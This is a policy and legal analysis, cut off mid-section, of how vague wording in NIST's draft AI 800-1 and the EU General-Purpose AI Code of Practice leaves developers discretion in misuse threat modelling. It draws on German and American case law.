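# Vague terms in government guidance on AI misuse threat models, and the discretion they leave to developers

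## What the guidance asks developers to do, and what its wording leaves open

Misuse threat modelling means working out in advance who might use an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do harm, what steps they would take, how much the model would help them, and what the result would be. The written account of this is called a threat model. Governments now ask the companies that build the most capable models to do this work, because a model that writes software or explains chemistry can also do so for people who intend harm.

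Officials have mostly described the work in broad terms, asking for "appropriate" safeguards, "state of the art" methods, and attention to "reasonably foreseeable" misuse and "severe" harm. The developer (the organisation that builds the model, which EU law calls the "provider") is the first to decide what those terms require, and sometimes the only one. Its discretion is the range of choices it can make while still plausibly claiming to follow the text. The width of that range depends partly on the wording and partly on the document's legal force.

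### A threat profile, worked through

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, breaks a threat model into entries called threat profiles in its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025). Practice 1.2 advises developers to list these profiles before they train a model and to identify four things in each: the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the harm itself.

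A criminal group that breaks into company networks for ransom has to find a weakness in software its victims use, get in, reach the files that matter, lock or copy them, and then collect a payment without the police tracing it. A model that finds software flaws automatically would help a great deal with the first step, and one that writes well would help somewhat with negotiating the ransom, but neither would help much with moving the money past a bank's controls.

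This is why NIST wants developers to assess the whole chain, not only the task the model does best. If the group has only two people who know how to launder payments, a model that finds ten times as many weaknesses will not bring in ten times as many ransoms, because those two people can launder only so much. A developer would overstate the harm if it looked only at finding weaknesses, and would dismiss it if it looked only at laundering.

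One capability can also belong in several profiles. NIST gives the example of automated vulnerability discovery, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use in different ways. NIST only names the two actors, so the remaining details in the table are illustrative.

| Part of the profile | Criminal group | Nation state |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A few people after money, short of technical skill | An intelligence service with trained specialists and years to spend |
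| Chain of tasks | Find a flaw that many firms share, break in, lock files, collect payment | Find a flaw in one chosen network, enter, stay unnoticed, copy secrets or prepare sabotage |
| Relevance of the model | Supplies skill that the group lacks | Saves time for people who already have the skill |
| Harm | Losses and stoppages across many firms | Stolen secrets, or the failure of an essential service in a crisis |

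The two columns lead to different findings about the same model, so a developer that writes only one will miss the other finding. For each profile, NIST asks developers to estimate the likelihood and impact of harm, and to compare the model with the tools the actor already has. The difference is the marginal risk, or the risk the model adds. The model may add little to the intelligence service's skill, but the eventual harm may be far greater than for the other profile.

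Much of the later work also depends on the list of threat profiles. NIST asks developers to record which evaluation tasks they used for each profile, and to compare the skill, time and money of their red team (testers who play the attacker) with those of a relevant threat actor. It also asks them to use the same profiles to judge whether theft of the model would raise the risk of misuse. A developer that leaves an actor off the list is therefore likely to overlook it in its tests and safeguards.

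Practice 1.2 is short, considering how much depends on it. NIST recommends that developers base the profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinions, plan for adding new profiles, and document how they chose them. The draft has two long appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. The practice itself sets no minimum number of profiles and names no actor that every list must include.

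### What force the documents have

The US AI Safety Institute, then a unit of NIST, issued a first version of its draft guidance on managing misuse risk in July 2024 and a second on 15 January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's announcement of the second version, describes the contents as voluntary best practices, which developers are not required to follow, and invites comments until 15 March 2025.

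The draft cites Executive Order 14110 as one of its legal bases and takes its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from that order, which the new administration revoked in the same month that the draft came out. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced in June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was renamed again after an order of 29 September 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

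NIST appears not to have finished or withdrawn AI 800-1. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page that lists such documents, describes it as a second public draft, but the page was last updated in January 2025 and would not show later changes. In late 2026, no final version appears among the recent items on NIST's AI news page, but this is weak evidence because an older item would have dropped off the page.

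Meanwhile NIST has published on neighbouring subjects. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft on running standard tests of language models. AI 800-3 covers the statistics of such tests. In October 2026 CAISSI and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these concern AI agents that act without instruction, not people who misuse a model. A revised guide to incident response may cover misuse in a "possible Part B", according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, but incident response begins only once something has gone wrong. CAISSI, which has changed its name twice since it issued AI 800-1, describes its remit in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and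 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The description covers voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, but does not mention AI 800-1. A developer that claims to follow NIST on misuse threat modelling is following that unfinished text.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally binds developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. Developers have had to assess and mitigate those risks, which include misuse, since 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce the duty followed a year later. For now, the main test of whether a model falls under the article is whether its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) puts about 33 models above that threshold, whereas the drafters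 of the accompanying code of practice had 5 to 15 companies in mind. One figure counts models and the other counts companies, but the gap still suggests that the article reaches further than the drafters expected.

The nearest European counterpart to a threat profile is the "risk scenario", an account of how a systemic risk from a model might materialise. It comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code); Article 55 itself contains nothing as specific. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's plain-language *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories commit to writing scenarios for each risk they identify, and they decide how many to write and in what detail. They also commit to setting and justifying their own acceptance criteria, the tests for whether a model's risk is low enough to proceed. These criteria must include measurable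 risk tiers, at least one of them above anything yet reached, and safety margins for what the assessment may have missed.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that signs can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but this is not conclusive evidence, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can still examine each case. A developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and, as Soder and Prović observe, may face closer scrutiny.

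The Code's history explains some of its compromises. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed untested binding norms for these models and proposed compulsory codes of conduct instead; codes of practice entered the Act in the closed negotiations that followed. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting, and thirteen independent experts led it. More than 1,000 participants could comment over four rounds, but only the model developers had dedicated workshops with the experts. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. The experts had no duty to reach consensus, but a code that no large developer signed would have achieved little. The text also had to satisfy the Commission and a board of member states, whose favourable assessments appeared on 1 August, one day before the duties took effect. Twenty-six companies signed, including Anthropic, Google,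 Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some commitments became weaker during drafting. Soder and Prović point out that earlier drafts had provisions for whistleblowers, while the final version only refers to an existing EU directive that would probably not protect staff in the United States. It is reasonable to attribute the Code's open wording partly to the search for signatures and partly to haste. The two are hard to separate because the experts may not disclose details of the drafting before July 2030 without the AI Office's approval.

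The United Kingdom has no equivalent statute for these models. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models and publishes guidelines but cannot enforce them, so their influence depends on the institute's expertise. Soder and Prović describe the institute as more a technical partner to industry than a regulator.

### Vagueness, generality and delegated choice

These texts contain three kinds of open wording that need different remedies, though critics tend to call them all "vague".

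A term is vague in the strict sense when it has borderline cases that no further facts would settle. The definition that NIST took from Executive Order 14110 includes models that enable powerful cyber operations against "a wide range of potential targets". A model that finds flaws in one obsolete program does not meet that description, while one that finds flaws in every common operating system does. Two engineers could agree on every fact about a model that finds flaws in three popular brands of office router, including the number of routers in use, and still disagree about whether the range is wide. The disagreement matters because the definition helps determine which models the guidelines cover. A numerical threshold would resolve it, but the exact cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary.

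A term is general when many different acts plainly satisfy it, as with NIST's advice to use "real data, case studies, or expert opinions." One developer might spend an afternoon asking its own security engineer about ransomware gangs, while another might spend three months consulting police investigators, insurers and the people who repair networks after an attack. Both would without question have used expert opinions, so the wording leaves developers a lot of discretion even though it is clear. NIST could narrow that discretion by asking for at least three outside experts, for instance, or for data from actual incidents in addition to opinions.

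A delegated choice is a decision that the guidance explicitly leaves to the developer. NIST introduces its objectives with examples of how organisations can meet them "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate to the risks" of their models. "Appropriate" and "proportionate" are both vague and general, but "deem" gives developers the most discretion because it lets them judge what meets those standards.

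The words "they deem" in NIST's draft leave the decision to the developer, and defining the adjectives more precisely would not change that. Suppose NIST defined a safeguard as proportionate whenever it costs less than the loss it prevents. The developer would still estimate the loss, using threat profiles it had chosen itself, and under the draft's wording its estimate would stand. To take the decision back, NIST would have to delete "they deem" or name someone else to make the judgment. Deleting those words would leave the phrase as vague as before, but an outsider could at least argue that the developer had got it wrong.

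NIST leaves this discretion to developers deliberately. It says that its practices may not suit every context, that other practices may achieve the same objectives, and that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources. It has reasons to delegate, since it says that methods for measuring misuse risk are still immature and that the initial developer has the most insight into how a model works. NIST also had little choice, because the guidance is voluntary and the agency cannot compel developers to make a threat model or accept someone else's.

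The reasoning is weak because the developer, though it knows the model best, may know little about the criminal group or intelligence service that might misuse it, and half of a threat profile is about such actors. NIST's draft supports this objection. It lists, among other difficulties, that developers may lack the specialist knowledge to assess some misuse risks, that information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and that organisations may not be able to simulate a malicious actor's resources.

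The guidance also varies in how much discretion it leaves developers. NIST suggests that a developer using alternative practices document why they work at least as well as those in the draft, but nobody has to read that documentation. The Code lets signatories set their acceptance criteria and choose the number of risk scenarios, but within a prescribed form, and they must justify the criteria in a document that goes to the AI Office. Because the AI Office has legal powers, a signatory has less discretion than a developer writing only for its own files, even where both texts leave the same choice to the developer.

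NIST asks developers to record how they selected their threat profiles and "judged" them "to have adequate coverage". This wording gives developers discretion in three ways. A list that omits hostile states may be a borderline case of adequate coverage. Many different lists would clearly be adequate. And although the sentence does not name a judge, the document is voluntary and addressed to developers, so the judge can only be the developer. A definition of "adequate" would address the borderline cases, and a minimum list of actors would limit the range of acceptable lists, but the developer would still be the judge under either change.

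### Rules and standards

The older legal distinction between rules and standards also applies to these texts. A rule specifies what it requires before anyone acts, while a standard states an aim or a quality and leaves someone to work out later what it required in a particular case. A caretaker told to "lock the laboratory at six" has a rule and knows in advance what to do, but one told to "keep the laboratory secure" has a standard and has to guess whether the owner would consider the precautions adequate after a burglary.

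The Code sets rules for reporting and record-keeping but relies on standards for the quality of the safety work itself. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory must report a serious incident that affects critical infrastructure within two days, give the AI Office its full safety framework (the document that sets out its risk tiers and planned safeguards) within five business days of confirming it, and keep its records for ten years. The Code also requires rigorous evaluations, suitable safety margins and a sufficient number of scenarios, but these are standards, so a signatory cannot know in advance whether its threat model will pass. Soder and Prović rightly call the Code, with its templates and timelines, more prescriptive than the voluntary commitments that came before it, but they also note that it calls for state-of-the-art safety measures without describing which ones.

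A duty can also be vague even when it includes a precise figure. The two-day limit applies only once somebody accepts that an event was a serious incident and that it affected critical infrastructure, and both are matters of judgement. NIST's draft has a similar gap on a smaller scale. The phrase "Before training a model" is about as close as Practice 1.2 comes to a rule, and it sets when the list must exist but leaves open what belongs on it.

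A vague term such as "appropriate" can be given a more definite meaning after a developer has applied it only if somebody has the authority to do so. Under the AI Act, the Commission can review a developer's risk scenarios and find them too few or too mild, which shows other developers how it interprets the term. NIST's draft gives nobody that power, so each developer decides for itself what "appropriate" means when it writes its threat profiles.

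## "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art"

NIST's draft lets developers meet its objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate and proportionate", so each developer judges whether its own measures are appropriate. A company would meet this standard by using a keyword filter that it believes will stop ransomware gangs from using its model, even if every outside specialist considered the filter useless.

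Other parts of the draft set standards that don't depend on the developer's opinion. Practice 5.1 recommends safeguards "proportionate to the model's misuse risk", and Practice 3.2 recommends security "commensurate with risk". A developer could be wrong about whether its safeguards meet these standards. But NIST offers all its practices only as examples, so developers have the same discretion under the stricter phrases. An outsider can still check whether the developer wrote its reasoning down, since NIST suggests recording the criteria for matching safeguards to capabilities and the argument that those safeguards are adequate.

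The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Under this definition, a measure isn't appropriate just because the developer believes it is. If anyone can get past the keyword filter by misspelling a word, the filter was already unsuitable when the developer approved it. The developer is still the first to apply the definition, but it can apply it incorrectly.

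"Necessary" is harder to interpret than "suitable", the other half of the definition. It could mean that a developer must do at least whatever the assessment can't succeed without, or that it need do no more than the purpose requires, which is how European lawyers usually read the word when they ask whether a measure is proportionate. An earlier draft of the Code leaned towards this second reading, as it called for measures to be suitable, necessary and free of excessive burden. The final glossary keeps "suitable" and "necessary" but drops the point about burden. A developer hoping to do less will still prefer the second reading. However, the first is favoured by recital (i), an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation without creating a duty of its own. It tells signatories to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

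### Where the chain of definitions ends

The glossary adds that a developer can act appropriately through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. It defines best practice as whatever the developers of models with systemic risk accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate such risks. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice."

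The definition of "appropriate" uses the other two terms, and the definition of "state of the art" uses "best practice". The definition of "best practice" uses neither of the others and depends instead on what a group of companies accepts, so the definitions are not formally circular. But these are the companies the Code is meant to hold to account, and there may be very few of them.

Developers can still reason in a circle when they apply the definitions to themselves. Suppose ten companies each write three scenarios for cyberattacks. Each could say that three is appropriate because it is best practice, and that it is best practice because the other nine do the same. All ten could be telling the truth even if none had looked at how criminals work.

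However, a shared habit is not enough to meet the definition, because developers must accept the method as the one that *best* assesses the risk. If the ten companies write three scenarios because that takes less work, but their own safety staff think a longer list would reveal more risks, then writing three is common practice but not best practice. This requirement is a weak check because an outsider would need the companies' internal discussions to prove that they hadn't met it.

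Suitability is a better standard than agreement among companies because it depends on whether the method works. If attackers use a model to get into water utilities through their billing contractors, and none of the companies' ten lists of scenarios included contractors, the lists missed a route that mattered. The companies might reasonably say that nobody could have known, but their agreement with one another would not have made the lists complete.

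Evidence from outside the industry can also change the state of the art, because developers are not the only ones who work on research and governance. Suppose a university team reconstructs fifty past ransomware attacks and shows that its method for building scenarios recovers forty of them, while the companies' usual method recovers twenty. Best practice would not change until the companies accepted the new method. The state of the art would arguably have changed already, and a developer bound to use it would have to explain why it still used the weaker method.

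"Forefront" is itself vague. It may include a single unreplicated paper, or a technique that works but costs more than a small company can pay. Samwald and colleagues don't require that anyone has tested a method, or that a developer can buy it, so the standard can be too demanding and also too easy to claim. A developer that has a language model write its scenarios overnight could describe the result as the forefront of technology, since few companies were doing this a few years ago, but novelty doesn't make the scenarios suitable.

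Taken literally, the definition also means that a method stops being state of the art once every developer accepts it as the best, because the state of the art must always go beyond best practice. A company that had used the best available method for years would fall below the standard once its competitors accepted that method too, even if nobody had invented anything better. The AI Office would be foolish to enforce that reading, and recital (i), which emphasises purpose, gives it a reason not to. But where the Code requires at least the state of the art, the literal wording does stop a developer from answering a complaint merely by showing that it did what its competitors accept.

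### What the Code requires of scenarios, tests and estimates

Under Measure 2.2, signatories must develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios", including as to their number and level of detail, for each systemic risk they have identified. Under the glossary, anything that follows "including" is part of the minimum, so a developer can't claim that "appropriate" applies only to the content of its scenarios and not to their number. But the measure doesn't specify how many scenarios are required or which actors they must include.

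The Code describes people who might steal a model far more exactly than people who might misuse one after its release. Samwald and colleagues describe a non-state attacker as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target, which is specific enough for a security team to plan against. The Code gives no similar figures for misuse. The omission is understandable, because misuse has as many targets as the model has uses, while theft has only one. Even so, a similar description of one criminal group and one intelligence service would have given every signatory the same starting point.

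Three further measures apply once a developer has its scenarios, and each of them requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods.

Measure 3.2 covers tests of the model, and an appendix partly defines the phrase for them. The tests must produce accurate results in the laboratory, provide reliable evidence about behaviour outside it, and give consistent results when other people repeat them. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the misuse actors in the relevant scenario could. The appendix suggests suitable qualifications, such as a PhD or three years of relevant work, and gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. An inspector could use these details to find fault with a particular test, such as one that two recent graduates ran in four days.

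Measure 3.3 covers risk modelling, which the glossary describes as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. This is threat modelling, but the drafters avoided that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, build on their scenarios, and take account of the information they have gathered. No appendix explains what counts as a state-of-the-art method, and the measure gives no examples.

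Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. The method must again be state of the art, but the result can take almost any form, including a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". One developer might choose "moderate" after months of work with police data and insurance records, while another might choose it in a meeting. The two entries would look alike in a summary, so anyone judging them would have to read how each developer reached its estimate.

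These measures require the scenarios only to be "appropriate", while the modelling built on them must be state of the art. If a developer chooses three scenarios badly, even excellent modelling will estimate only the risk from those three. A strict reading can partly close this gap. Risk modelling means specifying the pathways to harm, so a method that takes the scenarios as given, with no search for pathways they leave out, is hardly state of the art. On that reading, a serious omission breaches Measure 3.3 as well as Measure 2.2.

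### Three scenarios or thirty

Suppose two developers have models of roughly equal ability. Both must deal with cyber offence, one of four risks that every signatory has to treat as systemic. Developer A writes three scenarios for it and Developer B writes thirty.

The numbers alone don't show that either has done badly, because a scenario has no fixed size. "A gang attacks a hospital" and "a gang attacks a clinic" could be two scenarios or one, and A could easily turn its three into thirty by listing the victims separately. Requiring at least ten scenarios wouldn't solve this, since any developer could meet the minimum by splitting the scenarios it already had.

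The content of the scenarios is easier to judge. Suppose B's thirty scenarios are one line each and all concern criminal gangs, with a different victim every time. B has then done worse than a developer with three careful scenarios. B's scenarios lack detail, which Measure 2.2 explicitly covers. Its testers have to match the abilities of the relevant attacker, but "a gang attacks a hospital" doesn't specify the gang's skill, money or time. B has also left out intelligence services. The Code describes cyber offence as including both lower barriers for malicious actors and a greater impact from their operations, so B's list may adequately cover amateurs who become competent while omitting experts who become faster.

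Now suppose that the faults are A's. Its three scenarios all concern gangs, while B's thirty cover gangs, states and disgruntled employees in useful detail. The Code doesn't directly support the argument that A has fallen short because B did ten times as much. Best practice depends on acceptance among developers, which one diligent company's work doesn't establish.

B's list is still useful as evidence. The AI Office could take a scenario from it, such as an intelligence service using a model to find flaws in a power company's network, and ask A why nothing similar appears in its assessment. A might answer that one of its three scenarios already covers the same chain of tasks, or that its tests show the model gives such a service no help. If A has no answer, the complaint is that its scenarios are unsuitable for assessing the risk, which would be true even if B did not exist.

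The AI Office can make this comparison better than A can, because signatories report the results of their risk modelling to the Office, while the public sees at most a summary with sensitive parts removed. A may sincerely not know that its competitors consider intelligence services. The definition of best practice assumes that developers know what the others accept, which may often be untrue for the most sensitive parts of a threat model.

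In another version of the case, neither developer is at fault. A might describe three broad families of attack, each with its variations, while B lists the variations one by one. If the two assessments lead to the same tests and safeguards, they differ only in how they are organized. Someone might say that B had done more than was "necessary", but the extra headings do no harm unless they take up time that the testers needed.

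### When a simpler method is enough

Recital (a) gives Developer A a possible defence. Under it, appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a developer can conclusively rule out the systemic risk by less advanced means. This particularly affects Measure 2.2, which requires only appropriate scenarios. Given the recital, the starting assumption is that scenario writing should often be state of the art too, and that a developer needs a reason to do less.

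The exception makes sense for a model that plainly can't do the work. If a model fails to write a short program that copies a file, the developer doesn't need thirty scenarios to decide whether it could help an intelligence service break into a power grid. NIST recommends something similar for testing. Developers can start with cheap automated tests that may show a model lacks a dangerous capability, and should move to more costly and precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. NIST also says that cheap benchmarks sometimes suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm. This supports using them first, since a false alarm just leads to some further testing. It is much worse to conclude wrongly that a model is safe, and the most likely cause of that mistake is that the testers didn't try hard enough to get the model to perform.

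"Conclusively" is a high standard. The Code covers the most capable models, which are the least likely to fail simple tests, so the exception should rarely help with the risks that matter most. A developer certainly can't rely on the exception just because its three scenarios turned up nothing alarming, since there could be risks it didn't look for.

It is less clear whether the exception also covers Measures 3.2 to 3.4, which require at least state-of-the-art methods and contain no exception. On a strict reading, a recital about what is "appropriate" can't relax a requirement stated without that word. On a practical reading, the chapter is meant to assess risk, and an elaborate model of a danger adds nothing once a simple test has excluded it. The practical reading seems better for modelling and estimation, but the test itself should still meet the state-of-the-art requirement, because everything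 else then depends on it.

Recital (c) adds that the degree of scrutiny, particularly the detail of documentation and reporting, should be proportionate to the systemic risk. Developers need not repeat earlier assessments that remain appropriate. NIST's draft allows practices to vary with a developer's size and resources, whereas this recital bases scrutiny on the risk. Developers with equally dangerous models should therefore start from the same level of scrutiny, whatever their resources, although another recital allows simplified compliance for smaller companies.

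This requirement is circular, which is a bigger problem than anything in the glossary. A developer is supposed to examine greater risks more thoroughly, but it has to examine a risk to learn how great it is. Developer A can say that examining three scenarios is proportionate because the risk is low, then cite those same scenarios as its evidence that the risk is low.

Some of the Code's other requirements help to break this circle because they bring in information that A's scenarios did not produce. Signatories have to treat cyber offence as a systemic risk whatever their own view of it. They also have to gather information that doesn't depend on their particular model, and Samwald and colleagues list incident databases, expert interviews and studies of other models on the market among the ways to do this. If police records show intelligence services using comparable models, A has a reason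 to look harder before its own modelling has produced any results. The Code still leaves the breadth and depth of this search to A, since it requires only that they be "appropriate".

### A reactor and two tugboats

Lawyers were arguing about such terms long before AI developers had to interpret them. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) concerned a fast breeder reactor near Kalkar. German law allowed authorities to license a reactor only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the licence revoked, and a court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament had a duty to set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology.

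The Constitutional Court upheld the statute and described three ways a legislature can tie the law to technical progress, each more demanding than the one before. They closely resemble the terms in the Code.

| Standard in German law | How an authority works out what it requires | Nearest term in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised technical rules | Finds out what most practising technicians think | Best practice, although there only the developers' acceptance counts |
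| State of the art | Assesses the technical facts without waiting for general recognition | State of the art |
| Existing scientific knowledge and technology | Keeps up with the science as well | Methods beyond the state of the art, which the Code permits but doesn't demand |

The court acknowledged that majority opinion is fairly easy to establish but lags behind new technology. The state of the art avoids the lag, but agencies and courts have more trouble establishing the facts. The Code involves the same trade-off. The AI Office could find out what best practice is by sending a questionnaire to a dozen companies, but it needs people who can judge the research to determine the state of the art.

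Schmitz, writing about the same phrase in European rules on data and network security, notes that it has no standard legal definition and argues that the German ladder could be used at EU level. The ladder would help with the Code but doesn't fit it exactly, because the Code's definition mentions the forefront of *research* and so extends from the middle standard towards the top one. Suppose a published study shows for the first time that small gangs can use models to impersonate a company's suppliers, and nobody has yet turned the finding into a usable method. A developer would have to take the finding into account under the top standard but might wait until engineers had a tool under the middle one, and the Code's wording supports either view.

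In *Kalkar*, the German Federal Constitutional Court allowed parliament to leave the terms undefined because it thought that fixed safety rules would hold back both technical development and protection. Setting up rigid rules, it said, "would be regression at the expense of safety". Developers can fairly cite this in support of open wording, but the court said that undefined terms leave administrative authorities, and the courts if someone sues, to decide what the terms require. The reactor's operator could form its own view of the necessary precautions, but it needed a licence from officials who had made their own judgement. *Kalkar* therefore supports the use of vague terms but gives little support to the words "they deem".

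An American case deals with the other weak point, reliance on what an industry accepts. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges off the New Jersey coast. Hand (1932) recounts that the trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they lacked radio receiving sets, which would have let them hear the weather warnings. The crews had some sets of their own on board, but these did not work.

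The owner could argue that almost no one in the business did better, but this defense failed. According to the passage of the opinion that Whitney reprints for economics students, only one line equipped its tugs with radios, and the others relied on their crews, whose sets were "partly a toy". Judge Learned Hand wrote for the Second Circuit in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence but is "never its measure", because a whole trade may be slow to adopt new and available devices. Later courts have often quoted the opinion's conclusion that courts have the final word on what care requires.

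Ten developers who defend their three scenarios by pointing to one another are in much the same position as the tug owners. An American case does not bind the AI Office, but its reasoning fits the Code. The Code defines best practice by what developers accept, but "appropriate" still means that the practice must be suitable. The reasoning may also matter for users of NIST's draft. If someone sued a developer for negligence, a judge who followed Hand would not have to accept the developer's or the industry's opinion of what was appropriate.

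The comparison fails because Hand could point to a specific device, a radio that cost little, worked reliably if its owner maintained it, and would have greatly protected the barges. Anyone who claims that AI developers have "unduly lagged" in threat modelling has to identify what the developers should have been using.

### Whether there is a state of the art to point to

In ordinary IT security, an auditor can answer that question by consulting a document. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) explains that the law refers to the state of the art because technology moves faster than legislation, and that people can determine what the phrase requires from national and international standards or from examples proven in practice. The industry association TeleTrusT also publishes guidance on the subject, which it updated in June 2025. Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security*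 (2025) describes this guidance as not legally binding but often used in audits, procurement and official supervision.

The Code comes close to this in its provisions on protecting models from theft. It cites a report by RAND, an American research organisation, as relevant guidance and sets out specific precautions, including encryption with at least 256-bit security. For model evaluation, it has the appendix on rigour, staffing and time. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page introducing the Code, describes the chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices" for managing systemic risks. For risk modelling, however, the chapter only directs developers to use the state of the art, without specifying what that is.

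Earlier versions of the Code attached key performance indicators to its measures, but the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed them, strengthened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final text. There may have been no sensible indicator for a threat model, and a count of scenarios would certainly have been a poor one. Without indicators, the measures depended more on the three terms in the glossary.

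In January 2025, while the Code was being drafted, NIST described best practices for identifying and accurately measuring misuse risks, evaluating capabilities and monitoring misuse as still "in flux". It could refer developers to its existing guide to conducting risk assessments, but a general procedure doesn't specify which attackers to consider or how much a model helps them. Methods may have improved in the nearly two years since, but NIST's description suggests that in 2025 a signatory could have searched in good faith for an accepted best practice in threat modelling and found several candidates.

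If developers have not agreed on any method, there is no best practice for the state of the art to go beyond, as the Code's definitions require, and a signatory has no baseline for showing that its method is at the forefront. It could then defend nearly any serious effort as state of the art. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and as a possible sign of the norms that will shape expectations elsewhere. The problem could also spread if other governments borrow the chapter's wording, because they would then require state-of-the-art risk modelling without describing what it involves.

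The Code's chairs seem to have foreseen that the text would need supplementing. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, they recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, and asked the AI Office for continuing guidance on how to comply as the field develops. Signatories must interpret the chapter in accordance with any such guidance. They have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. If its members compared their scenarios there, they would have a better basis for claiming that a practice was accepted, although this would still be the industry's own view of its practices.

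The AI Office can find fault with a threat model even without an agreed method. It can compare two methods on the same problem, as in the imagined study of fifty ransomware attacks, and ask a developer why it chose the one that missed more attacks. It can also ask where the developer considered a specific pathway that is well documented outside the company. Both questions test the developer's choice against a fact the developer did not supply. Developer A, with its three scenarios about gangs, would find either question harder to answer than why it had not written thirty scenarios.

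## "Reasonably foreseeable"

A developer that leaves a route to harm out of its threat model may say it couldn't have foreseen that route. The EU AI Act leaves some room for this argument, because its definition of systemic risk covers only effects that have already happened or are "reasonably foreseeable".

### Where the phrase appears

Article 3(65) of the Act, which Samwald and colleagues reprint in an appendix to the Code, defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

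Harm that has already happened counts even if nobody expected it. For harm that hasn't happened yet, foreseeability can decide whether a developer has to assess the risk at all. It matters less for cyberattacks and the three other risks that every signatory must assess. But a developer whose model imitates voices has to decide for itself whether gangs might use it to extort money from thousands of families, and whether that would count as an effect on public security.

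The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for AI systems, the finished products built on models. It means use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. This definition suits a hospital scheduling tool, which has a clear purpose, but a general-purpose model hardly has one. Article 3(65) applies "reasonably foreseeable" to effects instead. Misuse still matters under that article, since *Recital 110* lists "conditions of misuse" among the factors that influence systemic risk.

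The Code repeats the phrase in several places, with different consequences.

| Provision | What the developer has to foresee | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(65) of the Act | Negative effects on the public | The risk may count as systemic |
| Recital (b) of the Code | The software, system design and computing power that will surround the model | The assessment should cover them |
| Measure 4.2 | That a risk will soon stop being acceptable | The developer must act before it proceeds |
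| Measure 7.2 | Conditions under which its safety justification would fail | The developer lists them in its report to the AI Office |

Recital (b) and Measure 4.2 are largely about the developer's own plans. A company that intends to sell its model with a web browser attached can't credibly claim that it didn't foresee that integration. Article 3(65) requires developers to make predictions about strangers, which is much harder.

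Measure 7.2 is useful because it makes the developer commit in advance to the conditions under which it considers its model safe. For example, a developer might write that its model is safe as long as attackers can't run more than fifty copies at once. If a customer then starts a service that runs thousands, the developer has to update its report.

In its instruction on threat profiles, NIST uses the broader word "possible" instead of "reasonably foreseeable", telling developers to "anticipate the possible ways" in which malicious actors might use a model. It makes the task manageable by recommending that they survey what people have done with "proxy models", which are deployed models with similar capabilities, and give priority to those that are widely used and studied. Developers should also consider weaker models, because if a danger already exists with a weaker model, that is a good reason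 to test a stronger one for it. NIST also suggests comparing past predictions with what happened, where that information is available.

Outsiders can check much of the evidence this method uses. The method works badly for the first model to reach a new level of ability, because it has no close proxy. NIST's partial answer is to let experts experiment with the model during training to look for misuse that nobody has thought of.

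### Four questions within the phrase

"Reasonably foreseeable" does not specify who must foresee a threat, when, in how much detail, or after how much searching. Which threats count depends on how a developer answers each of these questions.

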